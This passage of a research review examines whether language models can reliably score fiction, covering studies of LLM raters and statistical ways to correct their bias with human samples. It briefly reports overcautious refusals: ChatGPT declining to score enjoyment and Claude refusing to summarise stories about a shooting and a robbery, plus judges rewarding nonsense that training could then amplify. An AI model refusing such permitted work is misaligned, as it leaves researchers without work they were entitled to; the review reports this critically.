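But text-davinci-003 severely compressed the range, reducing a gap of more than a point to 0.15. Its scores for individual stories were only loosely related to the teachers', with Kendall correlations between 0.12 and 0.43. This is partly because the teachers hardly agreed with one another about enjoyment. Their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.08 for the human stories and −0.21 for GPT-2's.

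ChatGPT sometimes refused to score enjoyment, saying that an AI cannot experience it, and Chiang and Lee repeated the request until they got a number. ChatGPT also gave low marks to violent or profane stories, probably because of its safety training, which would be a serious fault in a rater of crime fiction. The comparison with GPT-2 was also an easy test, and a rater that can spot GPT-2's incoherent stories may not be able to choose between two competent ones. Chiang and Lee recommend model raters for quick checks during development and human raters before release.

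### Ranking systems

The case for model raters is stronger when their scores are used to rank systems rather than single stories. Chhun and colleagues had two models score 1,056 stories on six qualities, using four prompts three times each, for a total of about 150,000 ratings. They also ran some tests with two other models, including ChatGPT. The best rater, Beluga-13B, had an average Kendall correlation with human scores of 0.25 across single stories and 0.70 across systems. The correlation is higher across systems because averaging many stories removes much of the noise.

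For comparison, one person's ranking of the systems correlated at 0.73 with the average human ranking. That figure is inflated because each person's scores are part of the average. Beluga-13B therefore ranked these systems about as well as one more reader would have. The best of the older automatic measures reached 0.57, though with so few systems the difference could be due to chance.

The correlation of 0.25 for single stories is also better than it looks. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, it corresponds to a Pearson correlation of about 0.38, and the crowd workers' scores were so unreliable that even a perfect rater would have reached only about 0.53 to 0.75. Still, Chhun and colleagues conclude that language models "cannot be relied upon to evaluate a single story".

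They also found that giving the models the detailed guidelines that the human raters had used lowered the correlations, so better instructions may not fix the problem. People checked 100 of Beluga-13B's explanations and found that 31% made claims without pointing to anything in the story, though the scores may still be useful even where the explanations are not.

Chhun and colleagues then used their raters to score stories from newer systems, which no person had rated. Beluga-13B gave an average of 4.08 to stories by a 30-billion-parameter Llama model and 3.42 to stories by people. The earlier correlations don't justify this step, because they came from a set in which most of the machine stories were poor. They can't show whether the rater scores human stories fairly when the machine stories are fluent.

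*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), a more recent paper, did use human readers. It describes a method for training the small model Qwen3-4B to write better. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2 compared its output with that of other methods, and three professional annotators then compared 500 pairs of texts from the trained and untrained versions. The annotators preferred the trained version 70.5% of the time, and all three made the same choice in 70.8% of the pairs. Had they chosen independently with that preference, they would have agreed unanimously in only about 38%, so they were evidently responding to the same differences. This is good evidence that a gain measured by model raters can be real. However, detecting an improvement over an untrained 4-billion-parameter model is easier than ranking the best current models.

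### Choosing the story that readers preferred

*LitBench* sets a harder task, in which the rater sees two stories by people and picks the one that readers liked better. The pairs come from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where users post stories in response to prompts and vote for the ones they like. The dataset has 43,827 pairs for training, all from before 2023, and 2,480 newer pairs for testing.

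Its creators filtered the data to make the votes informative. They dropped stories with fewer than ten upvotes and pairs in which the totals differed by less than 25%. They kept a pair only if the more popular story had appeared later, so that it could not have won by having more time to collect votes. Because the more popular story was the longer one in 65% of the remaining pairs, they also removed pairs until length no longer predicted which story was more popular.

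The best untrained rater, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed with the votes on 73% of the test pairs. GPT-4.1 and two DeepSeek models scored 70% to 71%, and the weakest small models scored 58% to 60%. Training helped a great deal, and a trained Llama model with 8 billion parameters reached 78%. Another trained rater, which answered with a single letter, did almost as well, but its accuracy fell to 72% when the researchers trained it to reason before choosing.

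Whether 78% is good depends partly on how often a single reader would agree with the votes, which *LitBench* does not measure. It also depends on what an upvote means. An upvote on Reddit shows that someone came across a story and liked it enough to click, but that person may not have read the story it is compared with. *LitBench* acknowledges that humour, social dynamics, posting time and the author's reputation all affect the totals.

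Its creators argue that the votes reflect quality too. They used a program to extract 32 features from the pairs, and a simple model using only these features predicted 61% of the votes. Inner reflection, self-referential storytelling and dark humour counted in a story's favour, while sustained first-person narration counted against it more heavily than any other feature they list. When they read 50 pairs themselves, they noticed that winners often had a twist or a clever punchline. These may well be signs of skill, but they also seem to reflect the taste of one forum. In three of the prompts they tried on the untrained models, the researchers asked directly which story would get more upvotes, which is a different question from which is better written.

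Later results suggest that part of the trained raters' advantage is knowledge of Reddit. In *EnGRICH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that six public reward models scored between 57% and 70% on *LitBench*. Their own best rater, trained on a broad mixture that included *LitBench*'s training pairs, also reached only 70%. On five sets of writing comparisons from elsewhere, *LitBench*'s best rater scored 67% on one and between 47% and 54% on the other four, where guessing would give 50%. Many of these comparisons were between machine-written texts.

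*LitBench* also can't show how a rater treats machine text relative to human text, because people wrote both stories in every pair. A rater that added a large bonus to machine text would still score 78%, since the bonus would never apply.

A follow-up experiment used machine-written stories, but again did not compare them with human ones. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and the trained Llama rater picked the best and worst of each 64. Then 46 crowd workers judged the pairs, with 10 to 13 people reading each. They chose the story the rater had scored higher 56.4% of the time. The conference version of *LitBench* presents this as confirmation that the rater works on new stories, while an earlier version also drew attention to the "40% disagreement rate". The more cautious reading seems better supported, because these pairs were the extremes of 64 stories, where a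 good rater should find it easiest to match readers' choices. Careless crowd workers would have pulled the figure towards 50%, but it is still weak support for replacing readers.

More capable models do not clearly agree with experts more often. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested several newer raters on 526 expert-judged comparisons of machine-written creative texts. GPT-5.2 agreed with the experts on 53% of comparisons with a plain prompt and 57% with a rubric. The much smaller Qwen3-32B agreed on 61% to 64%.

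*Beyond Correctness* (2025) uses pairs of texts that are harder to judge than *LitBench*'s in one respect. It matched the two texts for length and excluded grammatical and factual errors, so a rater could not win by spotting mistakes. On the full set of 1,800 pairs, reward models that wrote out their reasoning reached 81.8% accuracy, while standard reward models, which return only a number, did little better than chance. This is the opposite of what *LitBench* found about reasoning. Accuracy also varied sharply between genres, so a rater with a good average could still fail on a genre such as comedy.

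### When models agree with one another

Human disagreement is a large part of the case for model raters. Kim and Oh (2025) measured it in *Evaluating Creativity*. Ten English teachers wrote 200 stories and GPT-4 wrote another 200. Eight people with advanced degrees in English literature scored all 400 from 1 to 3 on six qualities, including originality and elaboration. GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo scored them too. Each model was run in eight versions with different amounts of randomness and eight more in which it played a role, such as novelist or journalist.

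The eight people were unanimous on at most about 2% of the stories for any quality. GPT-3.5, in its eight roles, was unanimous on 96% of them for fluency, here meaning the number of ideas in the story. Kim and Oh take such figures as evidence that models rate more consistently and objectively than people do.

The first half of that is right, but complete agreement among eight people is a strict test. If each of them independently gave a story its most common score 60% of the time, all eight would match on about 2% of stories. Human panels can also agree well on some aspects of fiction. *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026), a survey, cites work from 2024 in which readers rating the psychological depth of stories reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.72. The models' ratings in that work had an average correlation of only 0.51 with the readers'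 ratings.

The claim of objectivity is much weaker, because raters that share an error also agree. GPT-3.5 in eight roles is still one model, with the same training and blind spots. Kim and Oh found two GPT-4 stories that broke off mid-sentence, and every version of both models gave them a 3 for elaboration, the mark for expert work. GPT-3.5 consistently gave one human-written story a 3 for originality while GPT-4o consistently gave it a 2, so at least one model was consistently wrong. The human raters' average was 1.38.

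Perfect agreement can even mean that the scores are useless. GPT-4o, in its eight roles, gave all 200 of GPT-4's stories a 3 for elaboration, which doesn't distinguish any story from another. Kim and Oh report this as an agreement of 1, but Krippendorff's alpha is undefined when every score is the same, because it needs variation in the scores. Still, if a model is consistent, its error stays the same, so a researcher with some human scores can measure it.

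### How far success on one kind of text carries over

The most impressive agreement with readers on individual texts comes from essays. In *I've Solved Content Discovery!* (June 2026), the blogger Philosophy bear had two Claude models, Haiku and Opus, score 57 entries in a review contest run by the blog Astral Codex Ten. Each model saw each essay in ten pairs, five times as the first essay and five times as the second, and scored both essays in the pair from 0 to 10. The average of the two models' rankings had a rank correlation of about 0.76 with the readers' ranking. Four of the five finalists in the sample were in the models' top five, and the other came 19th. Using both models cost about 50 cents an essay.

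Philosophy bear suggests that other attempts do worse because they try to match a single marker's noisy score and show the model one essay at a time. Here the target was an average over perhaps 32 readers, and the model always had another essay for comparison. If so, some of the weak results for single stories come from poor human data and poor prompts, and a careful set-up could do much better.

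The test has several limitations. The sample included none of the contest's winners, and readers' exact rankings were available for only about thirty essays. The rest were known only to fall in a broad band. The results were already public, so they could have been in the models' training data, although Philosophy bear thinks this unlikely. A file error also fused or cut short 14 essays in the first run, which Philosophy bear then repeated with corrected texts. A more important limitation for this report is that the test used essays. A reader can like an essay for its argument or for what it teaches, and a model that recognises those virtues may not recognise a good story.

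There is plenty of evidence that a model's success at rating one kind of text doesn't carry over to another. For JUDGE-BENCH, Bavaresco and colleagues collected 20 datasets with more than 70,000 items that people had already judged, and had 11 models judge the same items. None of the datasets is fiction, and the models are now out of date, but GPT-4o's Spearman correlation with people ranged widely, from 0.17 for one set of translations to 0.82 for the steps of solutions to maths problems. On recipes it reached 0.78, higher than the 0.65 correlation between a single person and the human average. No prompting strategy improved the results consistently.

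The quality being judged matters as much as the type of text. In JUDGE-BENCH, every model did poorly at judging how engaging a text was, which is close to what most readers want to know about a story. Models seem better at describing fiction. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) compared a model's labels with people's on 100 stories, for features such as genre, tone and completeness. The model agreed with the people's combined judgement 89.9% of the time, and the people agreed with one another 91.6% of the time. Researchers can probably use a model to count finished stories or horror stories.

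Bavaresco and colleagues recommend checking a model against human judgements on the particular task before relying on it. They add that even close agreement may mislead, since people and models can share a bias. For fiction, this would mean paying some readers to score a sample of the same kind of stories, by the same kinds of authors, as the model will later score alone.

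## The case that fiction must be scored by human readers

People write fiction to move, surprise, frighten or amuse other people, so part of a story's quality is its effect on readers. As far as anyone knows, language models don't feel these effects, so a model rater can only score features that usually accompany them, such as a striking image or a late twist. A story can have those features and still not affect readers. A writer who learns to include them, or a model whose training rewards them, can therefore raise the score without improving the story.

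In *Probabilistische Intuition*, Bajohr (2026) gives a comic example of signs of interpretation without understanding. In a 1978 panel of the comic strip *Nancy*, a boy called Sluggo, who seems to work in a fishing-tackle shop, holds up a tin of bait and says "They pay me in woims", which is "worms" in a thick Bronx accent. A 2023 blog post, largely or wholly machine-written, speculated at length about what the word could mean. It suggested a blend of "warm coins" and cited Umberto Eco on ambiguity in poetic language, but did not identify the word as "worms". A rater looking for signs of literary analysis would find several in that post. Bajohr leaves aside whether a model can interpret in the full sense, because the answer would depend on one's view of experience, intention and consciousness.

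A model's lack of feeling isn't enough to make the case for human readers, though. A model might predict which stories move people without being moved itself, just as a thermometer measures heat without feeling it. The case also depends on whether the signs of a moving story sometimes fail to match its effect on readers, and whether model raters follow the signs when that happens.

A model could easily miss how much effort a text takes to read. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (2026) finds that frontier models overuse constructions known to be hard for people to process, including rare word sequences and verbs made out of nouns. The study covered conversations and essays, not fiction, and the effect was smaller in the essays. A person makes the extra effort in every sentence, but a model does about the same amount of computation per token however awkward the sentence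 is, so it can recognize tiring prose only if it has learned what tires readers.

### Ten experts and fourteen tests

The best-known evidence for human scoring comes from Chakrabarty and colleagues. They reduced twelve short stories from *The New Yorker* to one-sentence plots and had three models that are now outdated, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3, write a story from each plot. The models' drafts were usually too short, so the researchers had the models expand each one until it was within 200 words of the original. Together with the originals, this produced 48 stories averaging 1,400 words.

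Ten experts (teachers of creative writing, literary agents and writers with master's degrees) then applied the fourteen yes-or-no tests. Three experts read each story without being told who wrote it, which gave 2,016 verdicts in all. The same three models also took the tests as raters, and the researchers compared their answers with the experts' majority verdict. These are the averages and four of the tests:

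| Test | *New Yorker* | Claude 1.3 | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Kappa among experts | Kappa, GPT-4 as rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtext (rhetorical complexity) | 88.9% | 5.6% | 11.1% | 2.8% | 0.66 | 0.00 |
| Ending | 91.7% | 33.3% | 19.4% | 8.3% | 0.48 | 0.02 |
| World-building | 94.4% | 58.3% | 41.7% | 16.7% | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| Originality of thought | 91.7% | 19.4% | 44.4% | 2.8% | 0.40 | 0.31 |
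| Average of all fourteen | 84.7% | 30.0% | 27.9% | 8.7% | 0.41 | 0.04 |

The magazine stories passed roughly three to ten times as many tests as the machine-written stories. The experts agreed only moderately on individual tests, with an average Fleiss' kappa of 0.41, but their totals for each story correlated at 0.69. Some of that correlation comes from the large difference between the two kinds of story, since any two readers who noticed it would have given correlated totals.

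The experts may also have marked down stories they suspected AI had written. They attributed more than 80% of the GPT stories to AI. But they more often took Claude's stories for amateur work, and those stories still passed only 30% of the tests, so suspicion can't explain most of the gap.

None of the model raters agreed with the experts much more than chance would predict. Their average kappas were 0.02 for GPT-3.5, 0.04 for GPT-4 and −0.01 for Claude. Chakrabarty and colleagues conclude that none of them correlates positively with the experts, which is a fair summary, although GPT-4's kappa exceeded 0.2 on two tests.

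GPT-4's kappa was 0.00 on five of the fourteen tests, and a rater that gives every story the same answer gets exactly 0. GPT-4 may have passed nearly every story on those tests, which would mean it was extremely lenient rather than judging at random. Such a rater is useless for choosing between stories, but a different prompt or scale might have produced more useful ratings. Kappas for single tests also can't show whether the models' total scores would have ranked the stories roughly correctly.

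Newer models do better on other tests of literary judgement, though unevenly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet predicted Reddit users' preferences fairly well in LitBench, but GPT-5.2 did only slightly better than chance against Chen and colleagues' experts. *When Reasoning Supervision Hurts* (2026), which uses the fourteen tests to generate literary reviews, cites a more encouraging finding that even small model raters produced rankings similar to people's on questions about literary works when they had reference answers to check against. Researchers can write such answers in advance for questions about what happens in a novel, but nobody can write one for how good a new story is.

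### Writers judge summaries of their own stories

A rater has to understand a story before judging it, and published stories are a poor test of understanding because a model's training data may include reviews of them. *Reading Subtext* (Subbiah, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) avoided this problem by using 25 stories that their nine writers had never put online. GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 70B summarised the stories, though Claude refused two, one about a shooting and one involving sex and robbery. Each writer scored the summaries of their own stories from 1 to 4 on plot coverage, faithfulness, coherence and interpretation. GPT-4 and Claude then scored the summaries on the same four criteria.

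Claude's scores had no significant correlation with the writers' on any of the four criteria. It gave the top mark for faithfulness to 85% of the summaries, while the writers gave it to 27%. GPT-4 did somewhat better, with correlations of 0.46 for coverage, 0.37 for faithfulness, 0.21 for interpretation and 0.18 for coherence. It also gave full marks for faithfulness to 64% of its own summaries, compared with 44% from the writers.

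Subbiah and colleagues conclude from these weak correlations and inflated marks that models should not replace expert judges for this task. The mistakes in the summaries suggest why the models were such poor judges of them. In one story, the line "The cold settled into me" means that the narrator dies on the summit, but one summary reported that the narrator decided to stay there. A rater that misses the same hint will not notice the error.

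This evidence is about reading and bears only indirectly on scoring fiction. The writers also knew what they had meant, an advantage no ordinary reader has. No other readers scored the summaries, so we can't tell whether a careful stranger would have matched the writers much better than GPT-4 did.

The writers could also be swayed by what looked impressive. Most of them went back and highlighted errors in the summaries, and the summaries they had given full marks for interpretation contained an average of 1.2 unsupported interpretations. Subbiah and colleagues suggest that the writers were impressed to see a model interpret at all.

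### High marks for nonsense

Christoph Heilig, an academic at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, tested whether signs of literary quality can fool a model rater. According to The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm*, a 2026 report from the news agency AFP, he began with three short, plain sentences in which a man walks along a street in the rain and notices a surveillance camera. He then rewrote them in more and more far-fetched ways, adding words from categories such as references to the body, film-noir atmosphere and technical jargon. He had OpenAI's models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, rate the results out of 10 for literary quality, and repeated the tests many times.

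The models consistently rated the nonsense higher. One of the most extreme versions, which included "eschaton pooling in existential void beneath fluorescent hum", got a high rating. AFP's report gives no scores, so the size of the preference is unclear. A difference of about one point on a ten-point scale would be a minor problem, but a jump from 3 to 9 would make the rater worthless for this kind of prose.

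The preference persisted when Heilig switched on the models' reasoning features, which have a model work through a question in writing before it answers. A model can use that writing to justify giving meaningless sentences a high score as easily as to question the score. Outside literary scoring, adding the nonsense to an argument could also raise or lower the models' assessment of that argument.

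A fault like this can spread through training, because companies use models to judge the output of other models. If the judge gives high scores to phrases like "existential void beneath fluorescent hum", the model in training will learn to write more of them. Years earlier, one of Chakrabarty and colleagues' experts had complained of a similar fault in machine-written fiction, in which sentences had the "superficial shape that we associate with figurative language" but no meaning behind it.

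The experiment seems to lack a human comparison, since The Star's report doesn't mention people rating the same passages. Three flat sentences about a man in the rain are hardly good fiction, and some readers might also rate something higher because it looks ambitious. Henry Shevlin, a Cambridge researcher who wasn't involved, agrees that the effect can short-circuit a model's judgement but isn't sure that people are so different. Even so, someone on a panel of ten readers would probably say that the extreme version is gibberish, a safeguard that asking the same model ten times doesn't provide.

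### Published or rejected

A model's grade can also depend on information outside the story. *When Evaluating Literary Fiction, Next-Generation Large Language Models*, an undated blog post by a novelist, describes an informal test. The novelist tells the model that a text came from "an author we have published 14 times" and asks for a grade from 0 (slush pile) to 100 (canonical), then repeats the prompt with "published" changed to "rejected". On short pieces, such as essays of about a thousand words, changing that one word can move the grade by 20 to 60 points.

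The novelist also tried it on a whole novel, the 450,000-word *Farisa's Crossing*. Gemini 3 gave the book 87 when the prompt included nothing about the author's record. The grade fell to 35 when the novelist added one sentence saying that the publisher had rejected the author's other work 14 times. Both grades came with articulate justifications that cited real weaknesses.

Someone who has seen only a page or two of a book might reasonably give the author's record some weight. After 450,000 words it should count for almost nothing, but here it lowered the book's score by 52 points. Still, the test used only one novel, written by the person running it, and reported one grade per prompt. Some of the 52-point difference could be ordinary variation between calls, though probably not most of it.

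*Everyone prefers human writers, including AI* (2025), a more careful study, supports the same conclusion. It is a controlled comparison of how people and models respond to labels saying who wrote a text. Depending on the label, raters counted the same feature for or against a text. Both people and models showed this bias, but it was stronger in the models.

### Are these only faults of particular models and prompts?

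Defenders of model raters can fairly reply that much of this evidence reflects particular models or badly designed prompts. The raters from 2023 are obsolete, and Heilig's results concern one company's models. The published-or-rejected problem can easily be fixed by leaving the author's history out of the prompt. The novelist who ran that test also found Anthropic's Claude models the most consistent, though still unreliable, and believes that models, used with care, judge submissions better than literary agents do.

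The reply is weaker against Heilig's experiment. The preference for nonsense persisted through several versions of GPT-5, even with reasoning. After Heilig published a similar experiment in August 2025, he noticed GPT calling some of his test phrases a "literary experiment", and he suspects that someone at OpenAI had trained it to recognise them. If so, the training didn't remove its preference for other nonsense. The novelist also found that the newest and most powerful models were more likely to fail the published-or-rejected test.

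Heilig could tell that the high scores were a mistake because he read the passages and saw that they were nonsense. Every attempt to fix a rater needs the same kind of check, and training a writing model against the repaired rater will tend to expose whatever the rater still overvalues. So the reply defeats the claim that a model can never score fiction, but developers still need readers to tell them when the scores are wrong.

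Human ratings are less decisive than the case for them assumes, however. Klinge, Ortlieb and Koller (2026) note in *LLMs Generate Kitsch* that machine-made works often get better ratings than human ones in controlled studies, yet can seem generic and hollow. The German news outlet n-tv likewise reports that many people find ChatGPT's short stories more gripping (*Kurzgeschichten von ChatGPT finden viele Menschen fesselnder*, 2026). Klinge and colleagues argue that models produce kitsch because of how developers train them. They found that readers do see machine stories as kitschier once the analysis accounts for what each reader means by the word.

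Kitsch is a problem for the view that a story's quality lies in its effect on readers, because kitsch moves people. If moving readers were enough, a sentimental story that made most of them cry would deserve its high score. Anyone who thinks it doesn't has to say which effects count and whose reactions to trust, and experts and general readers often react differently.

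## The case for scoring with both and correcting one by the other

The third view is that a model rater with a known bias is still useful, just as a bathroom scale that reads heavy is useful to someone who knows how far off it is. A model scores every story, readers score a random sample of the same stories, and the researcher uses the stories scored by both to correct the model's average.

### The difference estimator

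Suppose a model scores 1,000 stories and gives them an average of 4.6 out of 5. Readers score 60 of the stories, chosen at random, and give them an average of 3.4. The model's average for the same 60 is 4.5, so it is 1.1 points more lenient than the readers. With *M* for the model's scores and *H* for the readers', and a bar for each mean, the corrected average for all 1,000 is:

corrected mean = *M̄*(all) + [*H̄*(sample) − *M̄*(sample)] = 4.6 + (3.4 − 4.5) = 3.5

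The answer is 3.5 rather than the readers' own 3.4 because the 60 stories seem to have been slightly weaker than the full set. The model scored them 0.1 lower, so the readers would probably have scored the full set a little higher too.

The correction works because if the model scores stories *b* points too high on average, *b* is in both of the model's means and cancels when one is subtracted from the other. As *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) explains, both means must describe the same population, so the sample must be random. The model doesn't have to be a good rater. For yes-or-no scores, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that the corrected mean is unbiased at any sample size.

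Survey statisticians call this the difference estimator. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) extended it from averages to medians, regressions and other statistics, and the wider method is now known by that name. *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (Hofer, Maynez and colleagues, 2024) applied it to model raters. The paper uses invented data to illustrate the problem, for a system whose answers people would accept 73.3% of the time. A sample of 100 human verdicts gives a wide range of plausible values, from 65% to 82%. The model rater accepts only 70% of answers, and 5,000 of its verdicts give a narrow range that almost rules out the true figure.

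The corrected mean has its own margin of error. With *n* double-scored stories and *N* stories scored by the model, its variance is:

variance = Var(*H* − *M*) / *n* + Var(*M*) / *N*

Suppose the readers' scores have a standard deviation of 1, the model's have a standard deviation of 0.5, and the two correlate at 0.5. The variance of the gap between them is 1 + 0.25 − 2 × 0.5 × 1 × 0.5, or 0.75. Dividing that by 60 and adding 0.25 / 1,000 gives a variance of 0.01275 for the corrected mean, so its 95% interval is 3.5 ± 0.22. Strictly, the formula is for 60 stories drawn separately from the 1,000, but the overlap makes no difference with these figures. The readers' 60 scores alone give 3.4 ± 0.25.

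So a thousand model scores narrowed the interval by only 0.03 on each side. The readers' average was already unbiased, and someone who has it could ignore the model and lose little. The correction matters much more to someone who planned to report the model's 4.6.

### How many human scores it saves

The plain correction can even be worse than ignoring the model. If the correlation in the example were 0.23 instead of 0.5, the variance of the gap would be 1.02, slightly more than the variance of the readers' scores alone. The solution is to give the model's scores a weight, λ:

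corrected mean = *H̄*(sample) − λ × [*M̄*(sample) − *M̄*(all)]

A λ of 1 gives the plain difference estimator and a λ of 0 gives the readers' average. When the model has scored very many stories, the variance is:

[Var(*H*) − 2λ Cov(*H*, *M*) + λ² Var(*M*)] / *n*

This variance is smallest when λ = Cov(*H*, *M*) / Var(*M*), where it equals (1 − *r*²) × Var(*H*) / *n*, and *r* is the correlation between the readers' and the model's scores. This weighting therefore reduces the number of human scores needed by a share equal to *r*². *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback* (Zhou, Song and Zanette, 2025) shows the same result for comparisons between chatbots. At a correlation of 0.5 the reduction is 25%, so 45 double-scored stories give as precise an estimate as 60 scored by readers alone. At 0.23 it is about 5%, and the researcher still needs 57.

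In practice, the savings have been small. Zhou and colleagues saved at most 12.2% of human judgements with an off-the-shelf rater and 24.8% with one they had trained on earlier human judgements. Chhun and colleagues' best model rater, whose scores for single stories correlated with readers' at roughly 0.38, would have saved about 14%.

Better models can raise these figures only so far, because part of the variation in human scores comes from the readers. Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018), in *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, worked this out before model raters existed, using simpler metrics for summaries and answers to questions. If ρ is the metric's correlation with the average of infinitely many readers, and γ is the variance among readers of the same text divided by the variance among texts, then:

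saving = ρ² / (1 + γ)

For the overall quality of summaries, γ was 1, so even a perfect metric could have reduced the number of human scores needed by only half. The actual reduction was 7% to 13%. The maximum reduction equals the reliability of the human scores, so it can be low for fiction. In Chhun and colleagues' study, the crowd workers' averaged story scores had reliabilities of 0.29 to 0.56, so a perfect model could have reduced the number needed by 29% to 56%, depending on which quality was scored.

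The researcher must also estimate λ, usually from the same small sample. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) shows how to choose λ so that, with enough data, the result is never less precise than the human scores alone. That guarantee fails with very few human scores. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) sets a minimum of 15 human scores for its software. In the paper's simulations, corrected tests kept false positives at the intended rate even when several biases were combined, but ordinary tests on uncorrected model scores did not.

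### Why human and machine stories need separate corrections

A single correction gives the right average for a mixed set of stories, but it can put the authors in the wrong order. Suppose people wrote 500 of the 1,000 stories and a language model wrote the other 500, and the model rater is more lenient towards the machine's:

| | Human-written | Machine-written | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model rater's mean | 4.3 | 4.9 | 4.6 |
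| True gap, readers minus model | −0.7 | −1.5 | −1.1 |
| Corrected with one gap | 3.2 | 3.8 | 3.5 |
| Corrected with separate gaps | 3.6 | 3.4 | 3.5 |

Readers would slightly prefer the human stories. But correcting both groups by the same gap leaves the machine stories 0.6 ahead, as they were before, because subtracting the same number from every score doesn't change the difference between the groups.

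Estimating the gap separately for each kind of story requires more double-scored stories. With 30 of each kind and the same standard deviations and correlation as before, the margin of error on the difference between the two groups is about ±0.44, too wide to detect a difference of 0.2. Reducing it to ±0.2 would take about 160 stories of each kind. A study that compares several writing models needs a double-scored sample for each, because a rater may be lenient towards one model's style and severe towards another's.

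Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2025) prove in *LLMs Judging LLMs* that, in general, no analysis of model scores alone can replace this human reading. They assume unlimited data and a rater that makes the same errors on every author's work, or on every author's work except its own. With a two-point scale, such as pass or fail, analysis can still recover the true ranking of authors under fairly mild conditions. With three or more points, the same scores can fit different patterns of rater error that imply opposite rankings, and adding more model raters doesn't help. Story ratings nearly always use at least three points, and the assumption of equal errors is doubtful for fiction.

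### Separating a story's quality from a rater's severity

The difference estimator corrects an average. To correct the scores of individual stories for who happened to rate them, specialists in educational testing use the many-facet Rasch model. It represents story quality, rater severity and the difficulty of each item on the rubric as positions on one scale. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fits it to scores for summaries on a five-point scale, separately for human and model raters. In slightly different notation, its equation is:

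log [*P*(*c* + 1) / *P*(*c*)] = θ − *s* − δ − τ(*c*)

The left side is the log of the odds that a rater gives the score *c* + 1 instead of *c*. The odds rise with the quality of the text, θ. They fall with the rater's severity, *s*, with the difficulty of earning high marks on the criterion being scored, δ, and with the height of the step from *c* to *c* + 1, τ.

For example, take a story with a θ of 1.5, a quality of average difficulty (δ = 0) and a step from 3 to 4 with a τ of 0.5. For Carla, a severe rater with an *s* of 0.5, the right side is 0.5, so when she gives the story either a 3 or a 4, it is a 4 about 62% of the time. For Anna, whose *s* is −0.5, the right side is 1.5 and the figure is about 82%. In practice, software starts from the scores and finds the values of θ, *s*, δ and τ that best fit them. The estimates of θ show how the stories compare once severity is removed.

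This is possible only if the raters' stories overlap. If Anna reads one pile and Carla another, the scores can't show whether Carla is severe or her pile is bad. When only the authors' averages matter, a good design can make the adjustment unnecessary. *A Confederacy of Models* (2023) divided 65 stories into five groups, each with one story by each of twelve now outdated language models and one by a person. Ten creative writing students rated one group each. Every author received one score from every rater, so no author could gain from having more lenient raters.

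The Rasch model's weakness is that it gives each rater one severity for all stories. An LLM that scores human stories fairly and machine stories leniently will get a severity somewhere in between, which is wrong for both. A researcher can add a term for each combination of rater and author type, but needs human scores for both human and machine stories to estimate it. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) fitted Rasch models to nine LLMs' ratings of hate speech and found that the LLMs differed from human raters in severity, in how they used the scale, and in their sensitivity to question order and to which group a comment targeted.

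### Deciding whether a model can replace a reader

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) offers a yes-or-no test of whether a model can replace human readers, for researchers who would rather do that than correct the model's scores. It needs at least three people and 50 to 100 texts that they have all scored. The researcher sets one person aside and checks, text by text, whether the model or that person comes closer to the others' scores. Suppose Anna is set aside, and she gives a story a 5, Ben a 3, Carla a 4 and the model a 4. The model is closer than Anna to Ben and Carla, so it wins that story. A tie counts as a win for both.

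This gives two percentages for Anna: how often the model is at least as close as she is, and how often she is at least as close as the model. The model beats Anna if its percentage is significantly higher than hers minus an allowance, ε, for the greater cost of human work. Calderon and colleagues set ε at 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained raters and 0.1 for crowd workers. The researcher repeats this for every person, adjusts for the number of tests, and accepts the model if it beats at least half of them.

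They tried six models that are now out of date, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on ten datasets, none of them fiction. On nine datasets, at least one model passed with at least one prompting method. The results depended heavily on what the models judged. When rating emotional support for queer teenagers, every model passed on sensitivity, but all failed on four of the ten qualities, often those that required more emotional intelligence or understanding of context.

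Calderon and colleagues expect the test to be hard to pass when people disagree, because there is no clear target to match. With numerical scores, it can also become too easy. Suppose three readers' scores are roughly normally distributed and correlate at 0.3 with one another. A model that gave every story the average score, without reading any of them, would be closer to two of the readers than the third reader was on about 58% of stories, and would usually pass with 100 stories. In Calderon and colleagues' own results for one set of summaries, Mistral 7B had the weakest correlation with people, 0.12. Yet it had the highest rate of any model for being at least as close to the other people's scores as the person set aside was. They attribute this partly to an uneven spread of scores and suggest modifying the test for such data.

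*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) is a successor that suits story studies better because it lets different people score different texts. The researcher repeatedly draws three human scores per text, replaces one with the model's, and recalculates Krippendorff's alpha. The model passes if the researcher can be confident that the swap lowers agreement only slightly, by default by no more than a tenth of the existing disagreement. Alpha corrects for chance, so a model that gives every story the same score now lowers agreement and fails, unless the human readers hardly agree with each other. Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2, and about 100 texts are often enough.

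They tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video, again without fiction. The models passed in 35% of cases with a standard prompt, and in 47% when each model used the prompt that suited it best. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, passing on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one prompt. No model passed on persuasiveness, where people's agreement was only 0.31 and swapping in a model's score cut it to between 0.01 and 0.18. This is one of the more worrying results for fiction, because persuasiveness, like much of what people value in a story, is an effect on the reader.

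A model that fails either test can still be useful. For example, a model that ranks stories as readers do but scores them all a point too high may well fail, even though the difference estimator completely corrects that error.

### Panels of models

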